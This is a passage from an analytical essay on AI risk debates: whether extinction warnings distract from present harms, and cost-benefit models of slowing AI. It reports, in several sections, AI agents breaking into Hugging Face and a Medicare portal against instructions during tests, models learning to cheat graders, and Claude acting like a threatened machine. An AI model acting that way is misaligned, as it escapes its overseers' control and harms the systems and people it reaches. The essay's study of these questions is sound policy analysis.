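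The experiments measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Two other pieces of evidence also suggest that fear of losing control does not draw attention from present harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings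 about extinction compete poorly with other concerns for the public's attention.

None of this shows how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Money and researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 papers on AI ethics or safety at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,959 matched only their ethics keywords, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords, and 609 matched both. If fear of catastrophe had drawn most researchers away from AI ethics, we might expect far fewer papers on ethics than on safety.

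The numbers of safety and ethics papers are nearly equal partly because of the sources chosen. Two of the conferences specialize in the ethics and social effects of AI, and the count leaves out company reports and preprints, where much safety research appears. The safety category also includes work on making ordinary systems more reliable, so the number of papers about losing control must be much smaller than 2,874. A count of papers also can't show how many ethics papers there would have been if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

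O'Sullivan thinks money and prestige draw young researchers to work on superintelligence. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have studied how researchers choose between superintelligence and present harms.

Funding figures are also hard to interpret. Manifund reports that one large philanthropic funder committed $351 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025. *AI safety philanthropic capital* uses a stricter definition of safety work, which implies a total of only about $217 million for that year. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026) describes half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics and governance, and says that funding for such research has never been larger. Foundations often spread commitments of that size over several years, so we can't compare the half billion directly with the annual figures.

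Some public-interest work still receives little funding. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

These figures don't suggest that AI ethics has lost its funding, but they can't show whether it would have received more if donors had not funded AI safety. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people in effective altruism, who might otherwise have given it to global health. In that case, AI safety would have drawn more money away from malaria prevention than from research on discrimination. No study has traced where the money would have gone.

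### Legislation and news coverage

Nobody has measured how legislators divide their time between present and future dangers, so both sides argue from examples. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order mentioned discrimination and labor, but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. The British government also created a taskforce that focused on extreme risks.

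Swoboda and colleagues reply that the same executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

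These examples show that legislators have not ignored present harms, but they don't answer O'Sullivan's more specific complaint that future dangers receive the stronger rules. Testing that complaint would mean comparing what each law requires and how many officials enforce it. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such letters distract people.

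The evidence on news coverage similarly doesn't show whether stories about extinction replace stories about discrimination or stories about unrelated subjects such as sport. Häggström reports that after the surge of warnings in spring 2023, attention to AI ethics and resources for it seem to have grown substantially over the rest of the year. He cautions that this doesn't establish the cause. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so AI ethics could have gained attention even if the warnings had taken some away.

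### Who is responsible, and who gains authority

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, news reports often said they had "gone rogue." Ball objects that such language makes AI sound like a criminal or a natural force and hides the people responsible. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security and says the company could have stopped the agents at any time if its staff had been paying attention. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the builders of AI systems are accountable, not the systems themselves.

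They are right about who should answer for the damage, but we can agree with them without denying that the agents acted against their instructions. If a dog bites someone, we can say that the dog attacked and still hold the owner responsible for leaving the gate open. Premise 5 is also largely about Mitchell's condition that the staff had to be paying attention. A company that can switch an AI off will not do so unless it knows that something is wrong.

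O'Sullivan is more concerned with who makes decisions. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, a role that requires enormous investment, light regulation and control by a small group. When those leaders also say that superintelligence is inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it. Questions about surveillance or the treatment of workers, which any citizen can judge, then seem trivial beside a technical problem that only experts understand. O'Sullivan wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to decide on uses such as predictive policing.

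This is a good reason not to let AI companies decide how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. But O'Sullivan's own main example suggests that the companies' power comes from money rather than from their warnings. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candor. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire him, and employees threatened to leave. The board gave in and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI set aside its talk of saving humanity once that talk conflicted with profit. If so, Altman's authority came from money, and he would have had it without any talk of superintelligence.

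Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that technology executives were powerful long before they discussed extinction, and that tobacco and energy companies kept their influence by playing down risks. They also doubt that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. In 2024, for example, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to a US regulator that the company's agreements could prevent employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to spread fear of its own technology would have little reason to prevent such reports.

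O'Sullivan's criticism also applies better to some warnings than to others. An executive who says that only a responsible company should build superintelligence is asking for trust. The pause letter asked companies to stop, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru and colleagues agreed, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley funding should not make them either. They wanted to hear from people AI already affects, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants.

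### AI ethics and AI safety

The distraction charge is part of a longer dispute between two research communities. AI ethics researchers mainly study the harms of present systems, including bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, while AI safety researchers mainly study how to keep very capable systems under control. Aaronson said in 2022 that he had recently thought the two names meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

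The two communities also mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same community, and that a very small number of people provided most of the connections between the two. But about half of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the data had used keywords from both fields.

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected to find the AI safety and AI ethics communities each telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers sometimes say that their own subject matters more, as Hinton has, but they rarely object to work on bias. This difference doesn't show who is right, because people would have more reason to complain whether their subject was getting less attention or they only believed it was.

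Häggström argues that if people give a fixed amount of attention to the consequences of AI, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But he also considers that warnings about safety could make people more interested in the consequences of AI in general, including ethics. For example, suppose new articles about extinction replace five newspaper articles about present harms. If the warnings also lead editors to commission eight new articles about present harms, coverage of those harms rises by three articles, but if they commission only two, it falls by three. Evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger.

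*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others, and that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That goes beyond the evidence, which is mostly about public opinion.

Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the danger is real. If it is a ghost story, as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, even a little money spent on it is wasted, but if it is real, silencing people who work on it would be a serious mistake. The two sides rarely persuade each other about distraction because each relies on its own view of the danger. But even a real danger can receive too much attention, or too much of the wrong kind.

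The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, also criticizes the *Nature* editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. Setting aside the danger of losing control therefore requires extreme confidence that it is negligible, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had grounds for such confidence. He favors working on both this danger and present harms.

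Some safety researchers add that work on present harms can also reduce the danger. Brauner and Chan made this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI could make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a government weakened by misinformation might respond badly to a pandemic or to an AI that had escaped its operators. On the other side of the debate, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argues that attention to present problems could help prevent long-term ones. It points out that even a flawed and not very intelligent AI would be dangerous if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

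### Where the priorities meet and where they compete

Incident reporting is one measure that could serve both people focused on AI's present harms and people worried about losing control of it. A law could require companies to tell a regulator within a few days of discovering that an AI system had caused or nearly caused serious harm. They would report what the system did, what it had access to and how they found out. The regulator could then warn other companies that used the same system. The same office could handle reports of a chatbot that encouraged someone to hurt himself and of an agent that escaped from a test, and it would need the same power to demand records in both cases. A deadline might also have shortened the twelve weeks that passed before OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion into a Medicare portal.

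The law's details would determine whom it protected. If companies had to report only disasters, the regulator would never hear about discrimination. Even under a broad definition of an incident, discrimination might go unreported, because a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the software was unfair. Discrimination can often be detected only by comparing thousands of decisions, so the law would also have to require regular statistical checks. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

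The priorities compete more directly when a company decides how to use its staff. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from a model's training text. This could reduce discrimination, but it may do little about an AI that learns to cheat its graders later in training. A company with one free team might have to choose between cleaning the data and building monitors for its agents. Cleaning the data could sometimes serve both goals, since Kutasov and colleagues traced some of Claude's misbehavior to its original training text. But a team looking for racist text would not remove the science fiction that may have taught Claude to act like a threatened machine.

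Price's principle doesn't settle such choices. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. The first would certainly prevent 100 deaths from faulty medical software. The second would reduce the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, but nobody can currently tell whether the reduction would be one in a million or one in a billion. A reduction of one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than the first program, while a reduction of one in a billion would save only eight.

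A related worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could justify almost anything. Price points out that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are not tiny. But the choice between the programs depends on how much the second would reduce the danger, which could be very little even if the danger were large. People who want money for preventing loss of control therefore need evidence that the danger is real and that their methods work. Anthropic found that its new monitors reliably blocked replays of its agents' attacks, which is evidence that this method works, though only for the systems it tested.

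## What slowing AI would cost in lost benefits

Efforts to prevent loss of control could lead to deaths if they delayed treatments that AI would have helped to discover. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder." He also thought it was a mistake to fear that AI would decide to kill people, so he believed a delay would do great harm and bring no benefit.

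More recent versions of the argument are stronger because they come from people who think the danger is real. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated reducing the risk of extinction as humanity's main moral priority, at least if future people count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people alive today and concludes that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down, although he expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

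### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose AI would have prevented all of these deaths, and a year's delay means that one more year of them occurs. The delay costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

A delay that reduced the risk from 10 to 9 percent would save 80 million lives on average, which is more than would be lost by waiting. If it reduced the risk only to 9.9 percent, it would save 8 million.

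The assumption that AI would prevent every death is very generous. New treatments have to be tested in clinical trials, manufactured and distributed, which is why Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly. The table shows how the break-even point changes if AI would have prevented fewer deaths, and if we also count 100 billion people who might live in the future. The 100 billion figure is invented, and a long future could contain far more people.

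| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Break-even reduction in risk, counting people alive today | Also counting 100 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 points | 0.056 points |
| 50% | 0.375 points | 0.028 points |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.0056 points |

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Anyone who thinks it is should accept much longer delays. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

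The calculation also treats all deaths as equally bad. If AI would have given each of the 60 million people ten more years of life, and extinction would take 40 years from everyone, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 percentage points. The calculation leaves out any outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control, because there is no agreed way to compare that loss with a number of deaths.

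Two people can agree on the table's arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions about slowing down, because the table doesn't show how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured this. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5 percent can't expect any delay to reduce it by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 20 percent might expect a year of good safety research to reduce it by several points, or might think researchers would make no progress in that time. A delay could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

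### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, whose growth equation economists use to model an intelligence explosion, has also studied how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but adds a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year it runs. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

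How long to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that they all died first. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best choice is not to use the AI at all.

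Jones then considers people for whom extra wealth loses its value faster. In one version, well-being is

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption compared with today's American average. Jones chose the 7 to fit evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Well-being today is therefore 6, and even infinite consumption could only raise it to 7. With this formula and an annual risk of 1 percent, the best choice is to run the AI for just four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

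The same formula limits how much risk people should take, even for an AI that would make everyone infinitely rich overnight. A one in seven chance of extinction, about 14 percent, would cancel a rise from 6 to 7. But on Jones's assumptions, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is about 7 percent.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If the same AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. So in Jones's model, the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on medicine, and someone who expects AI to bring fast growth but few cures should be much more cautious.

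Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. But Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve it anyway, people would lose far less by going without AI.

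Jones's second model compares using AI with never using it, so we can't use it to decide whether to wait until AI is safer. He acknowledges that waiting might be best if safety research could reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

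### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrived safely, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy if

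(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That threshold depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, although some people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If safety research makes no progress, people should launch at once. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should wait about eight months, and if it removes half, about two and a half years. When research is extremely fast, the best wait gets shorter again, because the risk soon becomes small.

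These waits are short partly because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate. Under that assumption, 40 years of remaining life implies that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people are still far from old age. Putting 0.75 percent into his equations lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is somewhere between the two, but Bostrom's assumption overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting.

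Other changes to the model have smaller or mixed effects. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes about two and a half years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, they should launch at once.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. Not everyone's preferences follow this pattern. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and worries about AI killing him before he turns 65. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient accepts a risk for himself, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be accepting it for everyone.

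For many versions of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers could study the actual system instead of weaker ones. This assumes that a company can safely keep and study a system it does not yet consider safe to launch. But the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during tests. If the danger begins before launch, hurrying to build the system is riskier than the model implies.

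Bostrom doesn't claim his calculations settle policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, apart from the delay itself. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended. These possibilities are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

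### Stopping, pacing and restricting automated research

How much a delay postpones each benefit of AI depends on what people slow down, but the calculations so far are based on an equal delay to every benefit.

If the development of better models stopped, doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for existing ones, but any cure that needed a more capable model would have to wait. Lifland (2026) works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not safely do it alone.

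Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

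Amodei wants to "pace" AI, so that models keep improving but companies take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would delay the benefits of better models less than stopping would, but the loss is hard to estimate while people mean different things by "pacing". Leicht warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows how pacing would work, so its supporters may promise benefits it can't deliver and its opponents may attack policies nobody wants.

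A narrower approach restricts only the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Customers could still use the new model during that time, so a hospital or a drug company would lose benefits only later, when the next models arrived more slowly.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. The limit would lower the research share to 19 percent and raise the customer share to 51 percent. People would get more use out of today's models but wait longer for better ones. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing power for this research, starting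 in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a stronger agreement.

### The delays and limits of late 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to areas such as alignment, and that its current models remained available.

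Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

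Under the most generous assumptions about medicine, a three-day delay would lead to about 490,000 more deaths. It would prevent as many deaths on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 16,000. Six weeks of security work by people who would otherwise have made models more capable could plausibly achieve that, although nobody can measure so small a change. The delay is therefore poor evidence either that safety requires giving up large benefits or that companies are willing to give them up.

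Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait for each model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results don't independently confirm the project's forecasts. By the break-even calculation, reducing the risk by 0.26 points would be enough to justify a 126-day delay.

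Critics who want a full stop consider delays like these almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85, when the driver needs to stop the car. If the edge is as close as Häggström fears, he is right. But if we don't know how close it is, we also have to consider the benefits of continuing, and sick people whom AI could help might object to a long pause.

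OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. According to The Next Web, they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike a fixed delay, this rule would forgo few benefits if safety research went well and many if it stalled. It would also let people use any system below the limit, and those systems might include most of the AI needed for medicine.

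Such an agreement requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. If so, the limit could encourage the kind of training that Christiano blames for teaching models to cheat.

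### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions because they think limiting who can have powerful AI, through policies such as licenses and bans on freely available models, could make society less safe, whether or not any cures are lost. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, those companies gain power over everyone who needs it. Thousands of products may then rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one of them could affect all the products at once. And if someone stole a restricted model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defenses.

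Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. For example, governments can strengthen computer networks and public health, and make sure that many defenders have good AI. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, they argue, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse by increasing inequality and concentrating power.

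Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their rivals, pause to make their AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. The plan closely resembles Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause. Buterin argues that almost everyone in a race believes they are the good side, so a plan that trusts one group to win can justify anyone's attempt to dominate. People who fear losing control therefore can't assume that moving fast and being careful later is the safer way to keep AI's benefits.

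The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that building resilience takes time. A hospital may need years to replace insecure software, and a country may need longer to build enough vaccine factories. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare for an intelligence explosion before it begins, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have decades, but if they are wrong about premise 2, society might not become resilient in time unless something slowed AI development first.

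Slowing development also doesn't have to restrict access. A waiting period for every leading company would limit how fast they could improve their models, but not who could use the results. It would still give power to whoever enforced it, since inspectors would need to see how companies used their computers. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could push governments in a totalitarian direction. But a waiting period would avoid some of the damage a ban on freely available models could do. Hugging Face, for example, would still have had the free model it used to investigate the July attack, which a ban might have taken away.
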